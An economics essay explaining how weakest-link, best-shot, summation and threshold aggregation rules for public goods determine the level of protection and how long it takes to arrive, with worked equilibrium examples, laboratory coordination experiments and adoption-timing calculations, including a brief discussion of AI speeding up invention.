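# Weakest-link and best-shot public goods as a model of when defenses arrive

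## Public goods, aggregation rules and the offense-defense question

Economists distinguish weakest-link from best-shot public goods by how separate contributions combine. A public good is a benefit that one person's use does not reduce and that nobody can withhold from those who do not pay. For example, a sea wall protects every household in a town, including those that did not contribute, and protecting one household leaves no less protection for the others. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good for everyone, while the largest sets the level of a best-shot good. These rules also affect when a defense arrives. A defense that every party must put in place protects fully only when the slowest party has finished, whereas a defense that one capable party can supply for everyone starts working when the fastest has finished.

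People who contribute nothing to a public good still enjoy it, so each has some reason to leave the contributing to others. Economists call this free riding, and it usually leaves a community with less of the good than its members would together have been willing to buy. The strength of the temptation depends on what one more contribution adds, and for a long time the theory assumed that contributions simply add up. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) starts from the standard model, which Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian published in 1986. In that model each person divides an income between private spending and a gift to the public good, and the amount of the good is the unweighted sum of the gifts.

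The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that adding up individual contributions is only one way to determine the level of a public good that everyone receives. He called the function that turns contributions into that level the "social composition function". Other economists call it an aggregation technology, but the plainest name is aggregation rule.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Let x₁ to xₙ stand for what each of n parties contributes, and X for the level that all of them receive. The basic rules are then:

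- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a fair example of a summation public good. A ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air counts the same whoever made the cut, so a large cut by one country can replace small cuts by many.

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link public good with Anarchia, a low-lying island with no government, where each inhabitant builds a dike along his or her own stretch of coast. Once the sea comes over the lowest dike, the whole island floods. If nine islanders build to four meters and the tenth builds to one, a rise of slightly more than one meter floods all ten farms, and the top three meters of the other nine dikes are wasted. The economist Michael Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, collects further examples from the literature: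 a military front, a convoy that must sail at the speed of its slowest ship, a pretty village that one eyesore can spoil, and a chain bridge for which each member of the community supplies one link.

The standard example of a best-shot public good is missile interception. Several batteries around the island fire at a single incoming missile that would destroy everything on it. One hit is enough, and a second hit or a near miss adds nothing, so the islanders' survival depends on their most accurate battery. Research can work the same way. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the example of a problem on which the greatest research effort achieves the breakthrough for everyone.

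The strict minimum is a more extreme rule than it may seem, and Hirshleifer himself made a mistake in applying it. His short note *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) corrected one of the diagrams in his article. The diagram plots islander A's contribution on one axis and islander B's on the other, and draws A's indifference curves, each of which joins combinations that A likes equally well. Where A's dike is the lower of the two, its height alone determines the island's protection, so A gains nothing if B builds higher. A's curves in that region must therefore be straight lines parallel to B's axis. Any bend would mean that B's surplus height was worth something to A. Hirshleifer remarked that the faulty diagram would have been closer to correct for goods whose aggregation rule lies somewhere between the sum and the minimum.

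The rule also changes the incentive to free ride. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot, and their experiments supported this prediction.

Brooks objects to the island story on the grounds that a worried islander can build a dike around all of his own land, including the inland side, so that his neighbor's neglect cannot flood it. This objection matters for every later use of the story. Brooks works through the case of a square island split equally between two people. Each half has a coastline equal to two sides of the square, while a full ring around either half equals three. Protecting himself alone therefore takes an islander 50% more dike than guarding his coast, but it works whatever the neighbor does. The neighbor can then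 use the wall down the middle and needs to build only along his own coast. Together they build five sides' worth of dike, where four would have enclosed the whole island.

Brooks concludes that Anarchia is a poor example of a weakest-link public good. That seems right for voluntary building. But he accepts that the weakest link returns when the islanders share one outer dike with no wall between them, because raising one stretch above the rest achieves nothing. His argument therefore shows that a weakest link requires a shared enclosure and no affordable way to partition it. The second condition depends partly on price and design.

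### Rules between the extremes

Arce and Sandler think that the pure minimum and the pure maximum are uncommon among the problems countries share. Their softened version of the minimum is the weaker-link good, in which the smallest contribution has the largest marginal effect, followed by the next smallest. A better-shot good reverses the order, so the largest contribution matters most but the others still add something. They suggest that even Anarchia may be a weaker-link case, because hills and hollows could let extra height on one person's dike give some local protection.

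They illustrate the definitions with small tables of benefits for two players, each of whom contributes 0, 1 or 2 units. In one of their weaker-link tables, the benefit is 2 when one player has given 1 unit and the other nothing. It rises to 4 if the player who is behind adds a unit, but only to 3 if the player who is ahead does. In the better-shot table, the same contributions produce a benefit of 4, which rises to 7 if the player who is ahead adds a unit and to 6 if the player who is behind does. In both tables a lone contributor produces some benefit, whereas under a strict weakest link a lone contributor produces none.

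Their examples show how wide the middle ground is. The weaker-link examples include eradicating insect pests and crop diseases, precautions that network users take against computer viruses, and enforcing treaties against smuggling. They also include budget discipline within a monetary union, where members contribute by not doing something. Protection that requires every capable actor to hold back in this way is called restraint. The better-shot examples include monitoring the atmosphere, agents that neutralize pollutants, and developing vaccines. For polio, the world had both Jonas Salk's inactivated vaccine and Albert Sabin's oral one, and the second-best of the two still brought benefits.

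There are two handy ways of writing such rules down. Hirshleifer's is to rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each rank a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight equals one, the rule is summation. If w₁ equals one and the other weights are zero, only the smallest contribution counts, which is the weakest-link rule. Weights that fall as contributions grow give rules between these two. Putting all the weight on the largest contribution gives the best-shot rule.

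Cornes and Hartley use a more flexible form, known as CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each contribution to the power ρ, multiplies it by a weight β, adds up the results, and takes the ρ-th root of the sum. The value of ρ determines how well one party's effort can replace another's. At ρ = 1, with equal weights, the formula is ordinary summation. Below 1, low contributors matter more at the margin, which makes the good a weaker-link good. Above 1, high contributors matter more, which makes it a better-shot good. The result approaches the minimum contribution as ρ falls toward minus infinity and the maximum as ρ grows toward plus infinity. For example, raising contributions to the power −5 turns 0.9 into about 1.7 and 0.1 into 100,000, so the smallest contribution dominates the sum.

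The CES form and the tables of Arce and Sandler give different results when a party contributes nothing. In the CES form, one such party reduces the total to zero if ρ is negative, however much the others contribute, but not if ρ is between 0 and 1. "Weaker link" therefore covers both goods that survive one complete defector and goods that do not, so anyone who applies the label to a real defense should find out which kind it is.

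A threshold good works only once contributions or coverage reach a set level, as a bridge is useful only once it spans the whole river. Neither formula describes such a good. When each party can only take part or stay out, best-shot and weakest-link goods are special cases of threshold goods. A good that needs k participants out of n is a best shot if k is 1 and a weakest link if k is n. Many arguments over whether a protection "needs everyone" are about how far k lies below n.

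### One set of facts under different rules

Suppose ten operators run connected systems. Nine have protection of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tenth has 0.1. Giving each operator a weight of one tenth in the CES formula turns it into a family of averages, which keeps every result on the same scale. The first column of figures below shows the group's protection. The second shows it after the tenth operator improves by 0.1, and the third shows it after one of the other nine improves by 0.1 instead.

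| Rule | Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | Laggard rises to 0.2 | One leader rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A weaker link (harmonic mean, ρ = −1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Summation, divided by ten (mean, ρ = 1) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A better shot (quadratic mean, ρ = 2) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Best shot (maximum) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The harmonic mean for the ten operators is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their values. The nine operators at 0.9 together add 10 to that sum, and the one at 0.1 adds as much as the other nine combined, so the mean is 10/20, or 0.5.

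The operators are the same in every row, yet the group is either nearly defenseless or in good shape depending on the aggregation rule. A regulator who publishes average compliance has chosen the middle row, perhaps without noticing. The choice of rule matters even more for deciding where to direct additional effort. Under the mean, it makes no difference who improves. Under the harmonic mean, the laggard's improvement is worth about sixty times the leader's. Only the laggard's improvement counts under the minimum, and only the leader's counts under the maximum.

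Protection changes more abruptly under a threshold rule. If the good requires an average of 0.8, the group's average of 0.82 is enough, and it can ignore its laggard. If the good requires 0.85, the group has no protection. Raising the laggard from 0.1 to 0.3 would bring the average only to 0.84, which would still provide no protection, but raising it to 0.4 would provide the full benefit.

All of these figures are levels, like the heights of dikes, not probabilities. If 0.9 and 0.1 were independent probabilities that each operator holds out, and the group needed all ten to hold, its chance would be the product of the ten numbers, a little under 4 percent, which is lower than the minimum of 10 percent. The weakest-link rule is therefore not always the most pessimistic way to read such data, and it helps to establish what the numbers measure before applying any rule.

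### How to classify a defense

Applying these rules to a defense starts with specifying the stage, because a defense has to be invented, produced, adopted and maintained, and these stages need not follow the same rule. If one islander on Anarchia discovers a mixture of clay and straw that holds back twice as much water, the discovery is a best-shot good, because her neighbors can copy the recipe by watching her. Digging the clay out of a common pit follows the summation rule, because each cartload adds the same amount no matter who dug it. Raising the dikes follows the weakest-link rule. Upkeep does too, but it never ends, and a dike that was the highest on the island ten years ago may be the lowest now.

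Many disagreements about whether a technology is a best-shot or weakest-link good arise because people have different stages in mind. People who call vaccines a best-shot good are usually thinking of the laboratory, while those who call them a weakest-link good are thinking of the last district to vaccinate. Arce and Sandler classify the development of a vaccine as better-shot and the eradication of pests and crop diseases as weaker-link. Anyone who classifies whole technologies without naming a stage will get some of them wrong.

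Once the stage is settled, the next question is whether one party's failure harms the others. If it does not, the protection is a private good, like a lock on a front door, and no aggregation rule is needed. If it does, it matters how much the others would have to spend to cut themselves off from the failure. In Brooks's example of the inner wall, isolation costs half as much again. A party that can isolate itself cheaply faces a weakest link only while it chooses to stay connected. The weakest link is a real constraint when isolation would cost more than the protection is worth or would destroy what made the connection valuable.

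The best-shot rule requires that others can share in one party's success with little effort or expense. Intercepting a missile meets this condition without anyone copying anything, because destroying the missile protects everyone under its path. A recipe or a design meets it if the holder publishes it and the recipients have the means to use it. A holder who keeps the result secret or charges for it has not supplied a public good. If every recipient needs its own factory, trained staff and a budget before the design is of any use, the best-shot rule applies only to the invention, and some other rule applies to the steps that follow.

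It also helps to imagine that only half of the parties have the defense. If the group then gets about half of the full benefit, the rule is close to summation. If it gets almost none, and would still get almost none with nine tenths of the parties covered, the rule is weakest-link or close to it. A benefit that appears fairly suddenly at some partial level of coverage suggests a threshold. If a few of the most capable parties already supply most of the benefit, the good is better-shot.

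The classification depends as much on who counts as a party as on the stage. Protecting Anarchia is a weakest-link good for its inhabitants. But for a mainland that needs only one safe harbor among several islands, each island is a single contributor and the best of them is enough. The same defense might also be a best-shot good among governments, any one of which could pay for it, and a weakest-link good among the thousands of operators who must then install it.

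### Attack costs and the speed of invention

On Anarchia the threat is the sea, which does not respond to what the islanders build, but many threats come from people who spend money and effort on getting through. The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to hold off an attacker who spends a given amount. It favors defense if stopping a million-dollar attack costs a hundred thousand dollars, and offense if it costs ten million. The aggregation rule is separate and determines how the protection that many parties have bought combines into what each of them enjoys. A group can therefore be exposed even when the balance strongly favors defense at every site, because the good is a weakest link and one party has not spent its hundred thousand. Conversely, a large group can afford a very expensive interceptor if only one member needs to own it.

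The aggregation rule and the offense-defense balance both leave out time. AI affects timing through compression, the arrival of many inventions in far less time than usual because AI speeds up research. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the best-known statement of this idea, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate, they replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. About 200 days then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

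Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of AI research effort by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency with which models run grows about tenfold. Together these could support a 25-fold yearly increase in the number of AI researchers at a given level of ability. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little to it. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total begins to grow at roughly the AI rate, and technological progress speeds up as a result.

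This forecast is disputed. It assumes that the trends will last until AI matches human research effort, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of them to slow. They estimate that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electrical power and other inputs. The forecast also assumes that thinking is the main constraint on technology. A reader who believes that the main constraint is experiments, clinical trials and factories can accept all the growth figures and still reject the conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with this objection, since they expect the greatest speed-up where researchers can proceed by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

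It is enough for a model of when defenses arrive that invention speeds up more than adoption does. The case for that is considerably stronger than the case for any particular multiple, such as a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that people, and institutions with fixed schedules, are hard to hurry. They compare this to a century of normal technological change in which every human being is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In Anarchia, a tenfold speed-up in research would bring the better clay recipe in a tenth of the time, but the islanders would dig at about the same pace as before.

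## Who contributes, and how much, under each rule

An aggregation rule determines how much protection a set of contributions produces, but people decide how much to contribute. On Anarchia, each islander chooses the height of her own dike based on what she expects her neighbors to do. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the clearest model of such choices. Varian had in mind programmers and system administrators whose combined effort keeps a computer system running.

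In the model, each agent chooses an effort x. The aggregation rule F combines the efforts into one number, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. More effort always raises this probability, but each further unit adds less than the one before. An agent receives a value v if the system works and pays c for each unit of effort, so her expected payoff is:

v·P(F) − c·x

Varian predicts the agents' choices by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could gain by changing only her own. If an agent's effort alone determined the outcome, she would add effort until the value of a little more fell to its cost. This happens where v·P′(x) = c, with P′(x) being the rate at which extra effort raises the probability of success. This preferred effort rises with her ratio of benefit to cost, v/c.

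Suppose that Alma, Boris and Clara each look after one part of a system, and each gains 10 if it works. A unit of effort costs Alma 1, Boris 2 and Clara 5, perhaps because Clara has old equipment and few staff. Let the probability of success at effort x be P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which rises steeply from zero and flattens toward 1. The slope P′(x) equals the probability of failure, so each agent prefers the effort that lowers this probability to c/10, where c is the agent's cost per unit of effort. Alma would choose an effort of 2.30, which gives a 0.90 chance of success. Boris would choose 1.61, which gives 0.80, and Clara would choose 0.69, which gives 0.50.

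### Weakest link: matching up to a ceiling

Under the weakest-link rule, an agent gains nothing by exceeding the lowest effort among the others. She therefore contributes either that effort or her own preferred effort, whichever is lower.

Suppose all three supply 0.4. If Clara did more, she would pay more and the minimum would stay at 0.4. If she did less, she would save 5 per unit of effort but lose about 6.7 per unit in expected benefits. So she stays at 0.4, as do Alma and Boris, whose effort costs them less. The same reasoning applies at every common effort from 0 to 0.69, so each is an equilibrium. Above 0.69, Clara cuts back and the other two reduce their effort to match hers.

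The agent with the lowest benefit-cost ratio thus limits everyone's effort. In the best equilibrium the system works with probability 0.50, and in the worst nobody makes any effort and it never works. A planner maximizing total payoff would weigh the combined benefit of 30 against the combined cost of 8 per unit of effort, and would ask each agent for an effort of 1.32, which gives a probability of 0.73.

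Whether the three get from zero to 0.50 depends on their confidence in each other. Below Clara's ceiling, they are in an assurance game, in which each is willing to contribute if she expects the others to. If they promised each other an effort of 0.69, none of them could gain by breaking the promise. Such confidence would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all contributed.

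Summation goods are closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In Varian's model, Alma would supply the whole 2.30 under summation while Boris and Clara free ride. She stops there because a little more effort would benefit her only as much as it would cost her, even though it would benefit the group three times as much.

Under the weakest link, the three also have conflicting interests over moving from 0.50 to 0.73. Alma's payoff would rise from 4.3 to 6.0 and Boris's from 3.6 to 4.7, but Clara's would fall from 1.5 to 0.7. No assurance from her partners would persuade her to contribute 0.73, although their gains would more than cover her loss. The conflict comes entirely from their unequal costs. Varian shows that when the agents are identical, their best equilibrium coincides with the planner's choice, however many of them there are. If each of the three had the average cost of 8/3, confidence in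 one another would be enough for them to reach 0.73.

### Best shot: one supplier, but which one?

Under the best-shot rule, effort below the maximum is wasted, so two agents will not both keep contributing with certainty. Varian treats this rule as equivalent to summation and takes it as obvious that the one contributor will be the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio. In the example this is Alma, who would supply 2.30 and give the system a 0.90 chance of working. The planner would also pick Alma but, counting the benefits to Boris and Clara, would ask her for 3.40, which would raise the chance to 0.97.

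Varian's claim about who contributes does not hold in general. Suppose Boris supplies his preferred effort of 1.61. The system then works with probability 0.80, and Alma receives 8.0 without doing anything. If she took over, the probability would rise to 0.90, but she would have to supply all 2.30 units herself and would end up with only 6.7. She stays out, and so does Clara. Boris gets 4.8 and would get nothing if he stopped, so he continues. Nobody would gain by changing their own effort, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, although the group's total payoff is about 4 lower than when Alma supplies.

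The equivalence with summation fails because Alma cannot build on what Boris has done. Under summation, she could add 0.69 to his 1.61, which would cost her 0.69 and bring her a benefit of 1.0. Boris would then cut back and Alma would make up the difference, until she was supplying everything. Under the best-shot rule, raising the level from 1.61 to 2.30 would cost her the full 2.30.

If the only supplier is too weak, someone else will contribute. If Clara alone supplied 0.69, Alma would get 5.0 by contributing nothing and 6.7 by contributing, so she would contribute.

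| Outcome | Chance that the system works | Alma's payoff | Boris's payoff | Clara's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 0.50 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Weakest link, planner's choice | 0.73 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Best shot, Alma supplies | 0.90 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Best shot, Boris supplies | 0.80 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Best shot, planner's choice | 0.97 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

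Alma and Boris would each prefer that the other supplied the good, so both have a reason to wait. The problem can get worse as the number of capable suppliers grows. Suppose several identical parties each value a defense at 10, any one of them could supply it for 2, and none knows who will act. In the equilibrium where all of them act with the same probability, each must be indifferent between paying 2 and risking going without. The chance that all the others stay out must therefore be 0.2. With two parties, each stays out 20 percent of the time, and both stay out 4 percent of the time. With ten parties, each stays out about 84 percent of the time, and nobody supplies the defense about 17 percent of the time. If the parties can reconsider later, the defense may still arrive, but late. Agreeing in advance on who will supply it would remove this delay.

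### Larger groups with unequal costs

Adding agents also tends to lower the lowest cost in the group and raise the highest. Varian shows that if the agents value the system equally but differ in their costs, a larger group makes a summation good more reliable, because the lowest cost matters there, and a weakest-link good less reliable, because the highest cost matters.

Suppose the curve is the same, the value is 10, and each agent's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, the chance that the system works averages 0.25 with three agents and 0.09 with ten. Under summation it averages 0.75 and 0.91. The planner's choice for the weakest-link good gives an average chance of 0.50 at both sizes, because it depends on the average cost, which does not rise with the size of the group. For this good, the gap between the voluntary outcome and the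 best outcome for the group therefore widens as the group grows.

Hirshleifer concluded that group size makes little difference to a weakest-link good, since both the efficient amount and the amount people provide stay roughly constant as the group grows. This holds when the members are alike, as similar firms might be, but not for a group that includes every country in the world.

### Coordination failure in the laboratory

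Even the figure of 0.50 is correct only if the agents reach the best of their many equilibria. Varian thinks they are likely to, because they all prefer that equilibrium to the others. Hirshleifer was also optimistic. Experiments with small groups gave this view some support, but larger groups behaved very differently.

The best-known experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. As Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes it, groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played a weakest-link game for several rounds without talking to each other. Each student chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, and earned in dollars:

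0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the experimenters usually announced only the lowest number.

Choices varied widely in the first round and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the students were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort for some groups, so that choosing a high number carried no risk. In those groups, 84 percent chose 7 in the first round, and 96 percent had done so by the fifth. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game and had just seen one another choose 7, but they did not trust everyone to keep doing so when it cost money.

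Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two students stayed paired, 90 percent of the players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the pairings changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

The payoff formula explains much of the difference between pairs and large groups. Raising one's number by 1 costs $0.10 and brings in $0.20 only if everyone else has chosen a number at least as high, so it is worth doing if the probability of that is above one half. In a pair, a player needs to be just over 50 percent confident in one partner. In a group of 16, a player who treats the others' choices as independent needs to be more than 95 percent confident in each of them. If she is 90 percent confident in each, the chance that all fifteen choose a high enough number is only 21 percent.

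Crawford adds that learning makes the problem worse. In a simpler game, players choose either high or low effort. High effort earns 2 if everyone in the group chooses it and 0 otherwise, while low effort always earns 1. If players meet in random pairs, high effort earns more on average than low effort as long as more than half of the population chooses it. If everyone plays in one large group, a single player choosing low effort reduces the earnings from high effort to 0, so the others learn to avoid it.

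A less demanding rule seems to help. In another set of experiments that Crawford describes, groups of nine earned more when the median choice was higher, so the five highest choosers could keep the median up even if the other four chose less. These groups did not slide to the bottom, and nearly always settled at the median of their first round. But Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, point out that the median games also punished deviations much more heavily, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

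In *Evidence on learning in coordination games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin made a cleaner comparison by holding the payoff function constant. Devetag and Ortmann report that they used groups of five or seven and varied whether the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest choice counted. Players responded to both differences in the first round, and more strongly to which choice counted than to group size.

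### The effect of moving first

In the games so far, everyone chooses at once. If agents instead act in turn and can see what others have done, the first mover under the weakest-link rule knows that the others will match her up to their own ceilings, so she has no reason to hold back for fear that they will contribute less. Varian shows that only the best equilibrium then remains. In the example, Alma could safely supply 0.69 because she would know that Boris and Clara would both match her.

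Under the best-shot rule, an agent who moves first can leave the work to someone else. Suppose the group is only Alma and Boris, without Clara. If Alma moves first, she does nothing, because she knows that Boris will then supply 1.61 and leave her with 8.0. If Boris moves first, he does nothing, and Alma supplies 2.30. The group is therefore better protected when the less suitable supplier, here Boris, moves first.

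People may not act on such calculations if they resent the result. When Alma leaves the work to Boris, he contributes everything and gets 4.8 while she gets 8.0, and some people would rather go without the good than accept this. Bargaining experiments had led to a debate about how far perceptions of fairness explain behavior. To address it, Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, compared three sequential games for which the rival explanations predict markedly different behavior.

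Harrison and Hirshleifer's predictions about free riding held up strongly in their experiments when players moved in turn. When players submitted sealed bids at the same time, they progressed only partway toward the theoretical ideal.

Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, tested whether one player could improve a weakest-link group's outcome by choosing first in public. They used the payoff formula of van Huyck and colleagues with 108 participants at the University of Kent, most of them in groups of four that played ten rounds. In some games the experimenters picked a leader at random, and in others the leader was whoever chose first.

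Groups of four without a leader earned an average of 0.69 per round, slightly less than the 0.70 they would have earned if everyone had always chosen 1. The average was 0.74 with an appointed leader and 0.80 with a volunteer, a difference that was not statistically significant. Groups of three without a leader averaged 0.87, so having one fewer member raised earnings at least as much as having a leader.

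Leaders were most useful after a group had failed. In 37 groups with leaders, the lowest choice fell to 1 at some point. Twelve of these groups later reached a minimum of 5 or more, in every case because a leader chose 6 or 7. None of the 26 groups without leaders that fell to 1 recovered this far. But setting a good example was risky. Appointed leaders who chose 7 earned 0.64 on average, less than the 0.70 they could have had for certain by choosing 1, while their followers earned 0.81. Volunteers who chose 7 earned 0.82 and their followers 0.95. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that followers mostly did their part and that leaders chose high numbers too rarely. An organization that adopts a weakest-link defense early faces the same risk, since it pays immediately and benefits only if the others follow.

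### Hidden costs and communication

In the example, everyone knows that effort costs Clara 5. Governments and firms often do not know one another's costs, and this uncertainty reduces contributions even if they all trust one another's good sense. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) analyzes a weakest-link good for which each participant knows only her own cost. One of its motivating cases is two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, each with secret intelligence about the threat.

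Under the weakest-link rule, a participant's extra effort matters only if nobody else contributes less. In the best equilibrium, participants with higher costs contribute less, so her extra effort matters only if nobody else has a higher cost. She therefore behaves as if her cost were divided by the probability that nobody does. If her cost is 0.3 and that probability is 50 percent, she contributes as though her cost were 0.6. Because everyone holds back in this way, even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

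Barbieri and Malueg work out a case in which participants' costs are private and the average level of the good equals 1 minus the product of the number of participants and their average cost. With an average cost of 0.2, the level is 0.60 for two participants and 0.20 for four, and with five, nobody contributes. If costs were public and everyone contributed the amount preferred by the participant with the highest cost, the average levels would be 0.67, 0.50 and 0.44 for two, four and five participants. Secrecy therefore lowers the level only slightly for two participants but eliminates the good for five, even though they are just as able to contribute.

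Communication can solve this problem if participants can announce their exact costs. In the model, there is then an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth and do as well as if the costs had been public from the start. If they can announce only whether their situation is broadly favorable, which may be all that security rules allow, they cannot all be honest in equilibrium.

Communication also helps when the only difficulty is trust. Devetag and Ortmann describe two-player experiments in which coordination failure was common without communication, still significant when only one player could send a message, and absent when both could. In larger groups, coordination improved when all players first announced the number they intended to choose. A speech by one person was less reliable. Cartwright and colleagues cite an experiment in which a leader read out a statement urging everyone to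 coordinate, which worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

### From students to states and firms

Researchers disagree about how often weakest-link groups fail outside the laboratory. The economist Colin Camerer concluded in 2003 that coordination failure is common. Three years later, Devetag and Ortmann expected it to be the exception, since people outside the laboratory can usually talk, observe each other and meet again. They acknowledged that others had repeatedly replicated the original laboratory collapse, but they list many changes that improve results, including cheaper effort, more rounds in which to experiment, fixed partners and better information about what others chose. One experimenter built large successful groups by starting small and gradually adding newcomers who knew the group's history.

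This argument is persuasive for two neighboring countries or a handful of firms that deal with each other every week. It is weaker for thousands of operators who have never met and cannot see one another's precautions. A list of remedies shows that a group can avoid failure, but not how often real groups apply those remedies. Devetag and Ortmann themselves say that a survey of experiments can hardly settle how widespread coordination failure is, and that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether their results hold outside the laboratory.

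Governments may contribute more or less to real defenses than the students at Texas A&M did in the experiment. The students could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session, and each chose for herself, whereas a parliament may refuse to fund a contribution its government has promised. The students could also change their effort from one round to the next at no extra cost, while dikes take years to build. Slow construction makes a finished dike a credible sign of commitment, but it also increases the loss from trusting the wrong neighbor.

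A more basic limitation is that every player in the weakest-link games had the same payoffs and preferred the outcome in which all chose 7. The experiments therefore test only whether people can gain enough confidence in each other. They don't cover cases like Clara's, since she would not want to contribute as much as her partners even if she trusted them completely. Outside the laboratory, a party that contributes little may be waiting for reassurance or may already be contributing as much as it wants to, and its behavior looks the same in both cases. The difference is whether it would do more if all the others had already finished.

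## When protection arrives: first provider against last adopter

A party that contributes little today may just be late, rather than distrustful or unwilling. Even if every islander on Anarchia eventually raises her dike to four meters, the island stays exposed until the last one finishes.

The aggregation rules can be restated in terms of dates. Let t₁ to tₙ be the dates on which n parties get a defense working, and T the date from which the whole group is protected:

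- best shot: T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)
- threshold good that needs j parties: T = the jth-earliest of the dates
- weakest link: T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The minimum and maximum swap places when we compare dates instead of contributions, because a higher contribution corresponds to an earlier date. Under summation, protection has no single arrival date, since each adoption adds a share of it.

The earliest and latest adoption dates matter here, just as the lowest and highest costs did in Varian's model, and the gap between the two dates can be very large. Statisticians call the values in a sorted list, including the first and last, order statistics.

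### One hundred operators

Suppose 100 operators each install a defense after a delay that averages 2 years. The delays are independent and follow an exponential distribution, so an operator that has not yet installed the defense has about a 4 percent chance of doing so in the next month, however long it has waited.

With all 100 operators still to adopt, the first adoption comes after an average of 2/100 of a year, or about a week. The next takes another 2/99 of a year on average, because 99 operators remain. The gaps lengthen as fewer operators are left, and the last gap averages 2 years. The average time until everyone has adopted is therefore 2 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1), or about 10.4 years.

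| Rule | Protection begins with | Years after invention |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | the first operator | 0.02 |
| Threshold at 50 percent | half of the operators | 1.4 |
| Threshold at 95 percent | 95 percent of the operators | 6.0 |
| Weakest link | the last operator | 10.4 |

The two threshold figures are the times when the expected share of adopters, 1 − e^(−t/2), reaches the required level. The 95th operator adopts slightly earlier on average, after 5.8 years. With the same operators and delays, the group waits about 500 times as long under the weakest-link rule as under the best-shot rule.

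The last five operators account for 4.6 of the 10.4 years. There is a one-in-ten chance that everyone finishes within 7.6 years, and a one-in-ten chance that the last operator takes more than 13.7 years.

The time until the last adoption grows slowly with group size. With 1,000 operators it is 15.0 years, and each doubling of the group adds only about 1.4 years. Differences between operators can add far more. Suppose 90 of the 100 operators take 1 year on average and the other 10 take 11, which leaves the overall average at 2 years. Half of the group adopts within 0.8 years, but the last operator takes about 32 years.

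Differences of this kind are common among firms. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) compared companies whose work generative AI could in principle improve, measuring adoption by their hiring for AI skills. Companies with more technical and managerial capability in 2022 were more likely to adopt it. The single two-year average leaves out these differences and probably understates how long the last adopter takes.

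### Shared delays and permanent refusers

Treating operators' delays as independent is another simplification. Operators buy from the same vendors, answer to the same regulators and read the same news, so their delays are often correlated. The effect of this correlation depends on what they share.

The first and last adoptions move closer together when operators may all adopt on the same day. Suppose there is an even chance that one vendor will install the defense for everyone at once, after an exponential delay averaging 2 years. Otherwise, the operators act separately, as before. Each operator's own delay still averages 2 years, but the first adoption now comes after an average of 1.0 years and the last after 6.2. The vendor makes the weakest-link date earlier but the best-shot date later, because nobody gets the defense early when everyone has to wait for the same release.

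If the operators have only their average delay in common, the gap remains. Suppose that average is equally likely to be 1 year or 3 years. The last adoption still comes after 10.4 years on average, the midpoint between 5.2 years in the fast case and 15.6 in the slow one.

Some operators never adopt the defense. They may have gone out of business and left equipment connected, or the defense may cost them more than it is worth. If each of the 100 operators independently has a 1 percent chance of never adopting, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one never will, in which case a strict weakest-link defense never takes effect.

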